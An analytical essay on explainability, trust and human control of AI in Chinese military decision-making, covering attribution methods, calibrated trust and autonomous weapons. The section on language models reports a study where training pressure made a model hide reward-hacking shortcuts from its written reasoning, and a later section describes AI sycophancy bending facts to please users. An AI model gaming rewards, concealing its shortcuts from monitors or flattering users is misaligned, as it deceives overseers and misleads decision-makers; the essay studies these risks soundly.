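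In *UAV air combat intention recognition based on IC-SOR-DEN*, Wang Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to keep the rules and fix their weaknesses. They work at Shenyang Aerospace University and an aircraft manufacturer in Chengdu. Their model is an evidence network, in which each observation supports or weakens a conclusion according to stated rules. They object that earlier rules relied too much on experts' subjective judgement, so they derive some rules from statistics and combine them with experience. When a sensor reading is missing or faulty, a neural network predicts the aircraft's path, and the model uses the prediction to correct the evidence.

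This correction may well improve accuracy, but it makes the readable rules depend on a black box. An officer could follow every step from "the aircraft turned towards us" to "attack" without knowing that a network had only predicted the turn. The display would have to mark which observations came from a sensor and which from a prediction.

### Rules and knowledge graphs joined to a network

Cao and colleagues run two models side by side. One, a deep neural network, looks for patterns in the 12 features over time. The other, a knowledge graph, stores facts as links between things, such as a type of aircraft and the radar it carries. Each model gives a probability for every intention, and a procedure from evidence theory merges the two sets of probabilities. The combined model identified the intention correctly in 98.48 per cent of cases in data from a battlefield simulation. Cao and colleagues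 say it is also more interpretable and more trustworthy.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the decision this explains. In the simplest version of the merging rule, the computer multiplies the two probabilities for each intention and rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose the network gives attack 0.7 and feint 0.3, while the graph gives attack 0.2 and feint 0.8. The products are 0.14 for attack and 0.24 for feint, so the combined model favours a feint at about 63 per cent. The officer can look up the links in the graph that support this answer.

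Now suppose the network gives attack 0.95 and feint 0.05. The products become 0.19 and 0.04, and the combined model favours an attack at about 83 per cent. The network, which nobody can read, has outweighed the graph. The officer can still read only the graph, which favours a feint, so the only available explanation supports the opposite conclusion.

The simple rule also gives poor results when the two models disagree completely. If the network gives attack 0.99 and reconnaissance 0.01, while the graph gives feint 0.99 and reconnaissance 0.01, the products for attack and feint are both zero. Reconnaissance is the only intention left, and rescaling raises it to 100 per cent although both models gave it only 0.01. Cao and colleagues list poor handling of conflicting evidence among the weaknesses of evidence theory. They also warn that models easily confuse an attack with a feint, so conflict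 is likely in exactly the cases a commander cares about. A system of this kind should at least show the officer both sets of probabilities before merging them.

Other researchers at the same university have continued this line of research. Liu Xiangyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A data-knowledge dual-driven method for formation target intention recognition*, combine data with prior knowledge to judge the intentions of whole formations. Li Tianxin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Knowledge Graph-Based Method for Behavioral Intention Recognition of Aerial Targets*, name inadequate interpretability as one of the main faults of deep learning for this task. Their graph records when each relation held, and their model can either copy a relation from an aircraft's history or generate a new one. Copying could provide a natural kind of explanation, because an officer could look up the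 precedent. But they emphasize that the model recognizes intentions better than its competitors, which doesn't show whether an officer would understand it.

Cao and colleagues also use decision makers' experience to label the model's training data. The model therefore predicts the intention an expert would have assigned to an aircraft in a simulation. Even a perfect explanation would show the officer only why an expert would call this an attack, and the enemy pilot might intend something else.

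### Explanations computed afterwards

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and use a separate procedure to work out what influenced its answer. The methods below do this, and the explanations they produce can be wrong even when the network's answer is right. *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* (2024), an article on the Inquirer's technology site, instead gives the impression that the AI produces its own explanation.

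Liu, Yang and Huang use two such methods in a missile-defence system that ranks incoming targets and then decides how to intercept them. One, Grad-CAM, produces heat maps. Each filter in an image network makes a map of where in the picture it responded. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in each map would alter the final score, weights the maps accordingly, and adds them together. The other method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a single input, runs them through the network, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The weights show which parts of the input mattered in that case, but they may be wrong for even a slightly different case.

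Heat maps are popular because anyone can look at them. Zhang Jian, Zhang Yiran and Wang Zicong of the Wuhan Digital Engineering Institute write in *多层混合注意力机制的类激活图可解释性方法* ("An interpretable class activation map method with multi-layer hybrid attention") that the maps often have blurred edges, cover too large an area and lack detail. They propose a sharper version and test it on two large collections of everyday photographs, partly by measuring how well the highlighted area locates the object.

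That measure is risky for military use. For the tank recogniser that had learned to detect snow, an accurate heat map would highlight the snow. A method that always highlighted the tank would score better, but it would hide the fault from the tester.

*Air target intention recognition and causal effect analysis* (2024), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, instead estimates how much each attribute of an aircraft affects its apparent intention. The program uses similar aircraft from a database of earlier samples to stand in for the same aircraft with one attribute changed, then compares their intentions. If 80 per cent of similar aircraft with their radar on were attacking, but only 30 per cent of those with it off, the radar would seem to matter. An officer could easily follow this comparison, but its value depends on the database, because aircraft with their radar off may also differ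 in other ways.

### A Shapley calculation

Several Chinese papers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the network's inputs and the winnings are its score. Suppose the air-defence system has only two inputs, radar and speed, and its score for "hostile" is 0.1 with no inputs, 0.5 with radar alone, 0.3 with speed alone and 0.9 with both.

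The credit for an input is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

| Order | Radar adds | Speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Radar first, then speed | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Speed first, then radar | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Alone, radar would raise the score by 0.4 and speed by 0.2. The remaining 0.2 of the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 appears only when the network has both inputs. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally, so radar gets a credit of 0.5 and speed 0.3. An officer who saw only these credits wouldn't know that part of the score depended on the combination.

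The credits describe how the network reached its score, and they would be the same if the network had misjudged an airliner. If an enemy decoy had produced the radar echo, radar would still get 0.5. An officer can use the credits to decide what to check. Since most of the score comes from radar, a second radar at a different site would be more useful than another measurement of speed.

The calculation also needs a score for "speed alone", but most networks can't run with an input missing. Engineers have to replace the radar reading with something else, such as zero, random noise or an average reading, and their choice can change the credits. Suppose a different replacement raised the score for speed alone from 0.3 to 0.5 and left the other scores unchanged. Radar and speed would then get 0.4 each. The officer would no longer have a reason to check the radar first, even though the network,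 the aircraft and the final score were all the same.

The amount of computation is another limit, because the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Two inputs have four combinations, and the 12 features that Cao and colleagues use have 4,096. Engineers who work with images therefore group the pixels or estimate the credits from a sample of combinations.

### Radar pictures and the grass behind the tank

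The best Chinese demonstration of what these credits can reveal is *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li Weijie, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from the National University of Defense Technology. It examines networks that recognise targets in radar images. The team used MSTAR, a set of images that the American laboratory Sandia collected in the 1990s and that is still a standard test. They divided each image into the target, its radar shadow and the background, so they had only eight combinations of regions to calculate. They removed a region by replacing it with random noise.

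All eight networks examined scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the test images. The background accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the credit for their classifications, although it contains no information about the type of target. Four of the eight networks illustrate the range.

| Network | Test accuracy | Credit to target | Credit to shadow | Credit to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
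| AM-CNN | 97.2% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% |
| A-ConvNet | 95.7% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% |
| ResNet50 | 98.0% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 98.2% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% |

The network with the highest test score relied most on the background. For four of the ten classes of target, the target itself lowered A-ConvNet's confidence in the right answer.

Li Weijie and colleagues trace the problem to how the Americans took the radar images. The scenes were all flat grassland, but the grass differed in height, density and wetness from one class of target to another, and these differences affect the radar echo. The test images came from similar scenes, so a network that had learned to rely on the grass did well on them too. When the researchers evened out the brightness of the background relative to the target, the background accounted for a smaller share of the networks' decisions,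 though the largest networks still used its texture.

This is the same problem as the snow in the tank example, but it occurs in a real data set, and the usual test hadn't exposed it. The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding, because they depend on the noise the researchers used to replace each region. But earlier experiments also support the general finding, since networks could identify targets better than chance from pictures of the background alone.

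Hu, Zhu and colleagues at Xidian University in Xi'an point out another weakness of the standard Shapley calculation in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024). It treats a model's inputs as independent of one another, which can make its explanations wrong. For example, altitude and speed are related in real flight. If the calculation combines a helicopter's altitude with a fighter's speed, the network's output for an aircraft that doesn't exist affects the credits. Hu and colleagues first compress the many inputs of a radar image into a smaller set of features, and then calculate the credits for those features.

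Xiong and colleagues apply Shapley values to drones that learn tactics by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever earns a reward. A flight contains thousands of small decisions, too many for a pilot to read an explanation of each. Their method therefore uses a Bayesian network to find the key decision points along the drone's path, then calculates how much each input contributed at those points. The researchers also rebuilt the drone's set of inputs, and report that the drone became easier to explain without performing worse. They tested the explanations by removing inputs in simulation, which is the right kind of test because removing an input credited with a large contribution should make a difference.

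### Does an officer need reasons?

Zeng and Zheng state the requirement without arguing for it. The technical papers supply part of a case. Xiong and colleagues write that the black-box character of reinforcement learning makes the resulting tactics hard to understand and hard to trust. Li Lingmin, Hou and colleagues (2022), in a civilian survey of deep learning, go so far as to say that black-box models can't serve in some critical fields. If one adds the common view in PLA Daily that people must make the final decision, the argument is roughly this:

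1. An officer must check a machine's advice before acting on it.
2. Checking advice requires knowing the reasons for it.
3. Deep networks give no reasons.

Engineers must therefore either make deep networks explainable or confine them to lesser tasks.

Some military engineers give explainability less weight. *Review on intelligent decision in the military system of systems engineering research* (Wang Jikai, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compares the strengths and weaknesses of several decision methods. It lists dependence on data as the drawback of machine learning and doesn't mention explainability there.

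**There may be no time to check.** A missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar at 30 kilometres will arrive in 30 seconds. An officer who spends 20 of those seconds reading an explanation will probably lose the ship. The usual reply is that people can check earlier, by studying the system in peacetime and setting the conditions under which it may fire. This preserves the first premise but changes who needs the explanation. The tester needs it months beforehand, and the officer needs to know only that the conditions hold.

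Officers can also run short of time because a system recommends too many targets. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) reports that Israeli officials credited Habsora, an AI system that identifies targets, with greatly increasing the number of sites in Gaza that Israel could strike, from 50 a year previously. If a system proposed 100 targets a day and a proper check of each took half an hour, the checks would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six officers could do in eight-hour shifts. Since the enemy hasn't imposed the deadline, a headquarters could add officers or attack fewer targets. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker excuse than it is on the ship.

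**Testing may be an adequate substitute for explanation.** Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen that it worked. A commander might likewise rely on a network that has performed well in thousands of realistic trials. I think this is the most serious objection to the second premise, and it succeeds where future cases resemble the trials.

Conditions in war often won't match those in testing, because the enemy has every reason to make them different. The radar study also shows how a good test score can mislead. A better test, with every vehicle imaged on every kind of ground, would have exposed the fault, but someone would first have had to suspect the ground. Explanations help testers decide which conditions to vary, and the new tests then show whether the suspicion was right.

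Officers can also check some conclusions without knowing the reasons for them. If a network detects a missile launcher behind a hill, the commander can send a drone to look. The commander can't check a forecast that the enemy will attack from the south on Thursday, or a recommended campaign plan, in this way. The second premise is therefore much stronger for plans and forecasts than for identifying objects.

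Insisting on reasons, even for plans, can lead a commander to reject good advice. Hill and Blair (2025) open *Alien Oracles* with Ulysses Grant's stalled campaign against Vicksburg in 1863 and ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a strategy that seemed, by all training and experience, certain to fail. Grant's plan looked reckless to experienced officers, and it worked. A commander who accepts only advice that experience can confirm will reject the most original plans along with the worst. However, people remember Grant because his gamble succeeded. Without an explanation, a brilliant plan and a disastrous software error may look the same to the officer who has to choose. Grant could also answer questions about his plan, so doubters could challenge his reasoning.

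**The explanations may be false.** The methods described above do give something like reasons, so the third premise is too strong. But a Shapley value can depend on an arbitrary stand-in, a heat map can highlight the wrong area, and the readable half of a combined model can support a different decision from the one the model makes. A false explanation may be worse than none if it leads an officer to skip a check. An enemy might also try to manipulate the explanation, for example with camouflage that fools the network but leaves the heat map looking normal. Chinese civilian researchers have recognized this kind of danger for years. *A Survey on Techniques, Applications and Security of Machine Learning Interpretability*, by Ji, Li and colleagues, has security as one of its main subjects.

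The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion. A military could reasonably use an unexplained network for an important task if its officers can confirm the output independently, or if field conditions will stay close to those of the trials. Otherwise, it should keep the network out of the decision until engineers can show that their explanations match what the network does. Confining a network to "lesser" tasks is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because even a filter like Yang's can discard a crucial report.

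### Language models that write out their reasoning

Large language models seem to offer an easier solution, since they can give reasons in ordinary sentences. Chinese military researchers are interested in using them. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, describes typical military tasks for such models and the difficulties to expect.

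*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for command and control and prints some of its answers. One answer, to a question about how many steps a command decision usually takes, begins with analyzing the enemy, assessing the situation and drawing up a plan. This is a sensible description of how commanders decide. But if the model recommended an attack and listed these steps as its reasoning, the list wouldn't prove that it had followed them.

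Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text often helps people see what a model is doing, and it would be convenient for commanders and investigators. But it is also output from the same network, and it can leave out what produced the answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gives a clear example, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google's researchers went back to a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. They looked for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about them in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent.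 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore very probably made the mentions disappear. An inspector who counted only the mentions would have reported that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Even before the pressure took effect, the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine.

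A military could easily make the same mistake by deliberately rewarding a model for reasoning that sounds careful and follows doctrine. The model might then learn to write such reasoning regardless of what determined its recommendation. Other kinds of AI may carry the same risk. Liu, Yang and Huang feed signals from their explanation methods back into the training of their missile-defence system. This could make the system easier to understand, but it could also teach it to produce tidy explanations, so they would need to check after training that the explanations still match its behaviour.

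A tester can check whether a model's explanation reflects the real reason for its recommendation by changing the facts. If a model recommends the northern route and its explanation is that the southern bridge is down, the tester can change the input so that the bridge is intact. If the model still recommends the northern route but with a different explanation, the bridge probably wasn't the reason the first time. Testers can repeat this with hundreds of invented battles, but a commander with ten minutes might manage it only once or twice and will mostly have to rely on what the testers found.

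## How far a commander should trust the machine

A commander with ten minutes to decide can't repeat the testers' work, but must still judge how much weight to give the machine's recommendation. That depends on the commander's trust (信任), which can differ from one user to the next, unlike the system's trustworthiness (可信). If a nervous officer and a confident one use the same software for the same job but rely on it to very different degrees, at least one has misjudged it.

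Officers over-trust a system when they rely on it more than its performance justifies, and under-trust it when they reject output that is better than their own judgement. Calibrated trust matches the system's actual performance in each task and set of conditions, so it isn't the same as moderate trust. An officer may reasonably accept a radar's track of an aircraft without hesitation but ignore the same system's estimate of what the pilot intends.

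Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for people's relationship with machines. In *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, a civilian paper from Xi'an Jiaotong University, Wang Liang and Liu Yufei (2026) use the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. People can rely on an accurate clock, but they trust only someone from whom they expect goodwill. Software has no goodwill, so Wang and Liu call the relationship functional reliance, based on expected performance. The distinction is useful even to officers who still say "trust", because test results can correct how much a person relies on a machine but have less effect on the feeling that it means well, which can come from a friendly voice or sympathetic replies.

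Over-trust can also grow without any such feeling. Wang and Liu describe a "false sense of security" (虚假安全感), in which a long run of good results leads people to mistake familiarity with a system for knowledge of its limits. They watch it less closely, and when it meets a case it can't handle, they notice late and struggle to take over. Users of a very reliable system may therefore be poorly prepared for its rare failures.

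### When to follow the system

An example with invented numbers shows the value of calibration. An officer must repeatedly judge whether a column of vehicles is preparing to attack. Half the cases arise in conditions like those in which the AI system was tested, and half in unfamiliar ones. The system is right 90 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 60 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The officer, working alone, is right 75 per cent of the time in both.

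| Officer's policy | Mistakes in 100 familiar cases | Mistakes in 100 unfamiliar cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| Always ignore it | 25 | 25 | 75% |
| Follow it only in familiar conditions | 10 | 25 | 82.5% |

A headquarters that compared only the overall scores of the first two policies would conclude that the system made no difference. The third policy prevents 15 of the 50 mistakes, although neither the software nor the officer has improved. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) similarly argues that armies should pay less attention to the model's reliability and more to how well people and machines work together.

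The gain depends on the officer recognizing which conditions are familiar. If the officer classifies only 80 per cent of cases correctly, the overall score falls from 82.5 to 79.5 per cent. Guessing at random brings it back to 75 per cent, and an officer who is usually wrong would do better to follow either of the simple policies. So an officer needs to know little about neural networks but a lot about the trials, such as whether they included snow or enemy jamming.

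An enemy can also change the mix of cases. If 80 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, always following the system gives 66 per cent and the selective policy gives 78 per cent.

A confidence figure on the screen helps a commander only if it falls when conditions become unfamiliar. If the system in this example displayed "75 per cent" beside every recommendation, the figure would be accurate on average but would not help the commander decide which recommendations to follow.

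Wang and Liu suggest two aids to calibrating trust, both taken from civilian fields. Designers of self-driving cars define the conditions in which a car may operate, and Wang and Liu want designers of other systems to state where a system can work and where it should not. Developers of medical AI display the uncertainty of a prediction, the limits of the training data and the kinds of patient the tool is meant for. Both aids suit hurried decisions because most of the work is done in advance. In war, though, a commander may not know that conditions have moved outside the stated limits. Software can compare incoming data with its training data and warn of a mismatch, but a good decoy will resemble the training data and trigger no warning.

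### AI that bends facts to please its user

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned of another source of over-trust, AI sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to favour its user's views over the facts. Liu Zhen (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the newspaper considered it far more dangerous in military use than in daily life. A sycophantic model can endorse obvious errors, enclose its user in an "information cocoon" that reinforces existing prejudices, and support a choice already made by distorting assessments and leaving out alternatives. According to the article, this could lead to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage in areas such as command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

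According to Liu Zhen, the article attributes the problem to how developers train models and to feedback from people. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. The same week, Workers' Daily published a comment for civilian readers, *当心被AI的"甜言蜜语"牵着走* (2026) ("Beware of being led along by AI's sweet talk"). It adds that there is also a commercial motive, because flattery is the most direct way to make a product popular.

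A military that commissions its own models avoids the commercial motive to please users, but its models could still learn to do so from feedback. Zeng and Zheng want algorithms to keep improving in service. If developers did this by training a model on officers' ratings of how useful each assessment was, the model could learn to please officers. Scoring assessments against what later happened in the exercise would be safer.

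Sycophancy is hard for users to notice. 赛先生's *《科学》重磅：当AI变得谄媚，我们失去了什么？* (2026) ("When AI turns sycophantic, what do we lose?") summarizes a study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of people who asked AI for advice about personal relationships. Sycophantic AI made them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effect may be weaker among officers planning a battle, who have stronger reasons to want the truth than people in a personal dispute. But if it occurs among officers at all, their satisfaction with a system is poor evidence of its quality.

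A system's agreement tells a commander less if the system tends to echo the commander's view. Suppose a commander choosing between two readings of the enemy's plan is right 75 per cent of the time, and so is an honest system whose mistakes are independent of the commander's. They are both right in 56.25 per cent of cases and both wrong in 6.25 per cent, so when they agree they are right nine times in ten, and the commander can reasonably feel more confident. If the system always agrees with the commander, its agreement adds no information, and the commander is still wrong one time in four. If it echoes the commander half the time and otherwise gives an honest estimate, their agreed answers are right about 81 per cent of the time. A commander who took this system for an honest one would expect about half as many mistakes in those answers as actually occur.

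PLA Daily calls for action to keep sycophancy from harming operations. Possible measures differ in how well they would work under time pressure. Workers' Daily advises anyone who wants a professional opinion to tell the model explicitly to point out shortcomings. This takes seconds, but a model that tends to comply may find faults in a good plan as readily as in a bad one. A commander could instead ask for the best case for each of two plans without revealing a preference, which takes hardly any longer. But the command system may already contain the commander's preference, in earlier messages or a draft order.

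A better safeguard is for staff to record their own estimate before they see the machine's, and to keep theirs out of the machine's input. This is easy for a headquarters with an hour to spare, but a crew with half a minute can't do it, so the crew's protection would have to come from testing beforehand. Testers could give a model the same battlefield data many times while changing only the opinion of the officer who asks. The model is sycophantic if its estimate of the enemy's strength changes with the officer's opinion.

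The test should concern facts and forecasts, because some adaptation to the commander is desirable. A planning system ought to produce different plans for a commander who wants to hold a bridge and one who wants to destroy it, but it should give both the same estimate of how many tanks are nearby.

### Uncertainty that disappears from the screen

Even a system that does not flatter its users can make a commander too confident. According to PLA Daily's November article on uncertainty, better sensing, faster calculation and more precise action have made the battlefield more "transparent", but uncertainty is still hidden along the chain of command.

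Suppose, for example, that a sensor detects a vehicle, a recogniser identifies it, a third program infers what its unit intends, and a fourth recommends a response. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time when the steps before it were right, the whole chain is right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But if each program passes on only its most likely answer, the next one treats that answer as a fact. The last program may display a confidence of 90 per cent, because it measures only its own step. An older and patchier picture would at least have let the commander see where information was missing.

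One remedy would be for each program to pass on its two likeliest answers, with the probability of each, so that the last program could calculate how much the recommendation depends on them. The computer can do this quickly, but a commander cannot read a page of probabilities in thirty seconds. A short warning would be more useful, such as "This recommendation assumes the vehicles are real, but only one sensor has detected them."

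Zhang and Meng's proposal, published in the same newspaper later in November, would address part of this concern. They want the commander's picture of the battlefield to include probability assessments and continuous updates. But they also want algorithms to judge the reliability of incoming reports, remove clutter and deliver ranked intelligence instead of raw data. Like Yang's filter, such a system could discard the one report that matters as noise because it contradicts all the others.

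Some Chinese writers also expect machines to find connections in the data that people can't detect. They describe this as an advance from what people can understand (看得懂) to what machines can work out (算得出). Using these connections may well improve forecasts, but it also means that a commander would have to accept or reject some forecasts based only on the system's past record.

Another remedy is to prepare commanders to act despite uncertainty. In *辩证看待精确指挥* ("Taking a dialectical view of precise command"), a PLA Daily article of June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao write that floods of information can create new kinds of fog. They want commanders to use every technical means to get better detail, but also to practise deciding firmly when information is incomplete. Such practice takes place in peacetime, so it suits time pressure better than any extra display. It doesn't by itself produce calibrated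 trust, because a bold commander who doesn't know which parts of the picture are doubtful may make the same mistake sooner.

### The judgement to resist an algorithm

PLA Daily's December article on command skill argues that officers should meet the challenge of algorithms by reaffirming and strengthening the irreplaceable part that human wisdom plays in wartime decisions.

"Irreplaceable" covers two claims. The first is that people do some of the work of command better than machines. Only tests can settle this for a given task, and the answer could change as machines improve. The second is that people must do this work because they bear the final responsibility, and this could remain true even if a machine were more accurate. The first claim matters more for trust, because an officer who overrules a system on the assumption that human judgement is superior will make the results worse wherever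 the system is better, as it is in the familiar half of the earlier example.

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) discusses what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's trained ability to grasp a whole situation rapidly. An officer with this ability can quickly sense that a recommendation is wrong, so the December remedy could work under time pressure if officers acquire the ability first.

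Command intuition grows through practice, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that having AI always at hand erodes it in several ways. One is automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output instead of using one's own judgment. Another is algorithmic monoculture, in which everybody consults the same models and nobody notices what those models miss. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how fast the skill fades, but the mechanism is plausible because people generally get worse at what they stop doing.

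The same danger applies to the databases of past wars and exercises that Zhang and Meng look forward to. They hope these will turn the art of command from the sudden insight of a few military geniuses into a shared resource. A young officer could then draw on far more experience than one career provides. But if every officer draws on the same database, an enemy who finds a flaw in its lessons can exploit it against all of them. Officers who only look up lessons may also never develop the judgement that the December article calls for.

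Exercises could train both skills if their directors sometimes switched the system off and sometimes planted false recommendations. The directors would have to count the good recommendations that officers rejected as well as the false ones they accepted, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### The case for faster decisions

Other Chinese military authors worry more about being slow. In August 2026, the Ukrainian site InternetUA described two articles in the latest issue of *China Military Science*. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, writes that the PLA should collect and analyze vast amounts of combat data to display the situation in real time. He wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time. The aim is to stay ahead of the enemy in situational awareness,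 command decisions and psychological warfare.

The other article is by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology. InternetUA reports that they want to strengthen joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and develop plans. This gives the machine a more modest role than Zhu does. Both articles are in line with Xi Jinping's call in July for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI.

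The argument from speed is older than these articles. PLA Daily (2021) printed a version of it in May of that year, which said that decisions based only on commanders' experience had come to look dull and slow. It gave a series of times for the full cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting:

| War | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
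| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost simultaneous |

The series is weak evidence about command as a whole. Its last entry refers to drones that both find and strike their targets. Choosing to hit a vehicle already in view is a much smaller decision than choosing where an army should attack, and the series doesn't show that generals now have to plan campaigns in seconds.

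For urgent decisions, however, the case for speed is stronger than the warnings suggest, because haste affects people too. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, points out that stress, uncertainty and organizational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. Suppose the officer in the earlier example is right only 55 per cent of the time when hurried, while the system is still right 90 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 60 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Following the system everywhere gives 75 per cent, and following it only in familiar conditions gives 72.5. The calibrated policy is now to follow the system even in unfamiliar conditions, where it performs poorly, because the officer would do worse.

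This holds only if the officer has to choose one of the two answers immediately. The officer often has a third option, such as moving out of range or waiting for another sensor. The consequences of a mistake also matter. A 60 per cent chance of being right may be enough for launching a decoy but far too low for firing at what could be an airliner.

### Whether the two lines conflict

These writers are partly discussing different decisions. "Decision-making" can mean choosing which interceptor to fire at which missile, or whether to begin an offensive. Zhu Xiaoqian's position conflicts with the December article if he wants to automate both kinds of decision, but not necessarily if he wants to automate only the first. The news report doesn't make clear which he means, and its wording has been translated. The scholars' group proposal is easy to reconcile with the warnings because commanders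 would still do the planning, with a machine's help.

The disagreement is clearer over optimal plans. Zhu wants algorithms to produce them, while Zhang and Meng argue that the best plan keeps changing during a fight and that commanders should choose an adaptable one. An officer who receives a plan labelled "optimal" has little reason to look for another, although it is optimal only if the program's assumptions about the enemy are right. Showing the officer three plans, with the odds and weaknesses of each, would encourage comparison.

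At a headquarters, speed and caution can often coexist. Suppose a staff needs two hours to prepare a plan and a machine needs ten minutes. The commander could spend half an hour looking for missing alternatives and doubtful assumptions and still issue the order 80 minutes earlier. The warnings are a reason to spend some of the time saved on checking, while the wish to stay ahead of the enemy is a reason to use all of it to act sooner. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao take a sensible middle position when they write that speed has to serve the effect of the whole operation, and that a commander should control the tempo, slowing down as well as speeding up.

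A crew facing a missile has no such time to divide, and there the conflict is real. Some of the pressure comes from the machines themselves. In May 2020, PLA Daily printed a warning that AI could greatly weaken or even remove human supervision. By speeding up one side's decisions, AI also leaves the other side less time to respond, which makes both more inclined to strike first. If each army speeds up because the other has, officers on both sides may have so little time that following the machine is their best choice. Training in judgement would not help them much by then. Commanders and governments would have to protect the time for judgement earlier, when they decide which systems to deploy and how close to the enemy to put them.

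## Human control of the weapon and responsibility for what it does

Controllability (可控) is people's ability to direct, limit, interrupt and stop a system. One way to control a weapon is to decide which systems to deploy and where. Controllability has at least five parts, and a weapon can have some of them without the others, though Chinese authors tend to write about it as a single quality.

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol a valley for two hours. Before take-off, officers set limits on where it may go, what kinds of target it may attack and when it must return. During the flight they supervise it, which takes a working radio link and enough attention to notice a problem. They can interrupt it, for instance by cancelling one attack while the patrol continues, or stop it by ending the patrol. If something goes wrong, they also need to recover by getting the drone back into a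 safe state, finding the fault and fixing it in every drone with the same software.

Limits on a weapon still work when its radio fails, but they can't cover a situation that nobody foresaw. Interrupting requires a link and enough time to use it. Stopping requires a safe way to do so, since a drone that shuts down in the air will fall on whatever is below. A simple naval mine has only limits. The crew laying it chooses where it goes, and afterwards nobody can supervise or interrupt it.

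### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers in many countries describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and acting. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval before it fires. With a human on the loop, it fires unless somebody intervenes. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human supervision. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) writes that PLA Daily uses the same three terms and describes commanders as delegating limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene.

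The difference between a human "in" and "on" the loop matters most when the operator does nothing. With a human in the loop, the weapon then doesn't fire, while with a human on the loop it does. The operator may do nothing because the target looks right, or because there are too many other targets on the screen. If each of 100 drones raises one question every five minutes, the operators face 20 questions a minute. At ten seconds a question, that is 200 seconds of work every minute, which takes more than three people working without a break. If an army assigns one person to the swarm, it has a human on the loop in name, but most attacks will go ahead unchecked.

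The terms also describe single decisions better than whole weapons. A drone can fly its route without human help and still wait for approval to fire. So when an author writes that a human must be "in the loop" (人在回路), the reader has to work out which decision the author means.

### The August article on military agents

The question arises in "Grasping the laws of building military agents", a PLA Daily article by Kong, Chen and Sun, published on 19 August 2026. They define a military agent broadly, as the sum of intelligent hardware, autonomous algorithms and rules of interaction, and give it three main features. It is autonomous, whereas people control traditional weapons directly. It is distributed, with many agents working as a swarm or network and achieving more together than they would separately. It also evolves, because it keeps learning and improves its own algorithms in combat.

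Their warning about loss of control (失控) starts from the first of these features. They argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the less predictable it becomes and the more likely it is to depart from its intended goal. In a complex battle, a highly autonomous agent that misjudges or gets out of control could do irreparable harm or even set off a catastrophic chain reaction.

The first step, that autonomy reduces predictability, is too general. A naval mine explodes without a human decision at that moment, yet its behaviour is easy to predict. Autonomy reduces predictability when the machine has many options and chooses among them in situations its designers didn't foresee. Kong and colleagues want this kind of autonomy, so the step holds for their agents. The mine also shows that a predictable weapon can still be outside human control, since people can know that it will explode when a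 ferry passes and be unable to prevent it.

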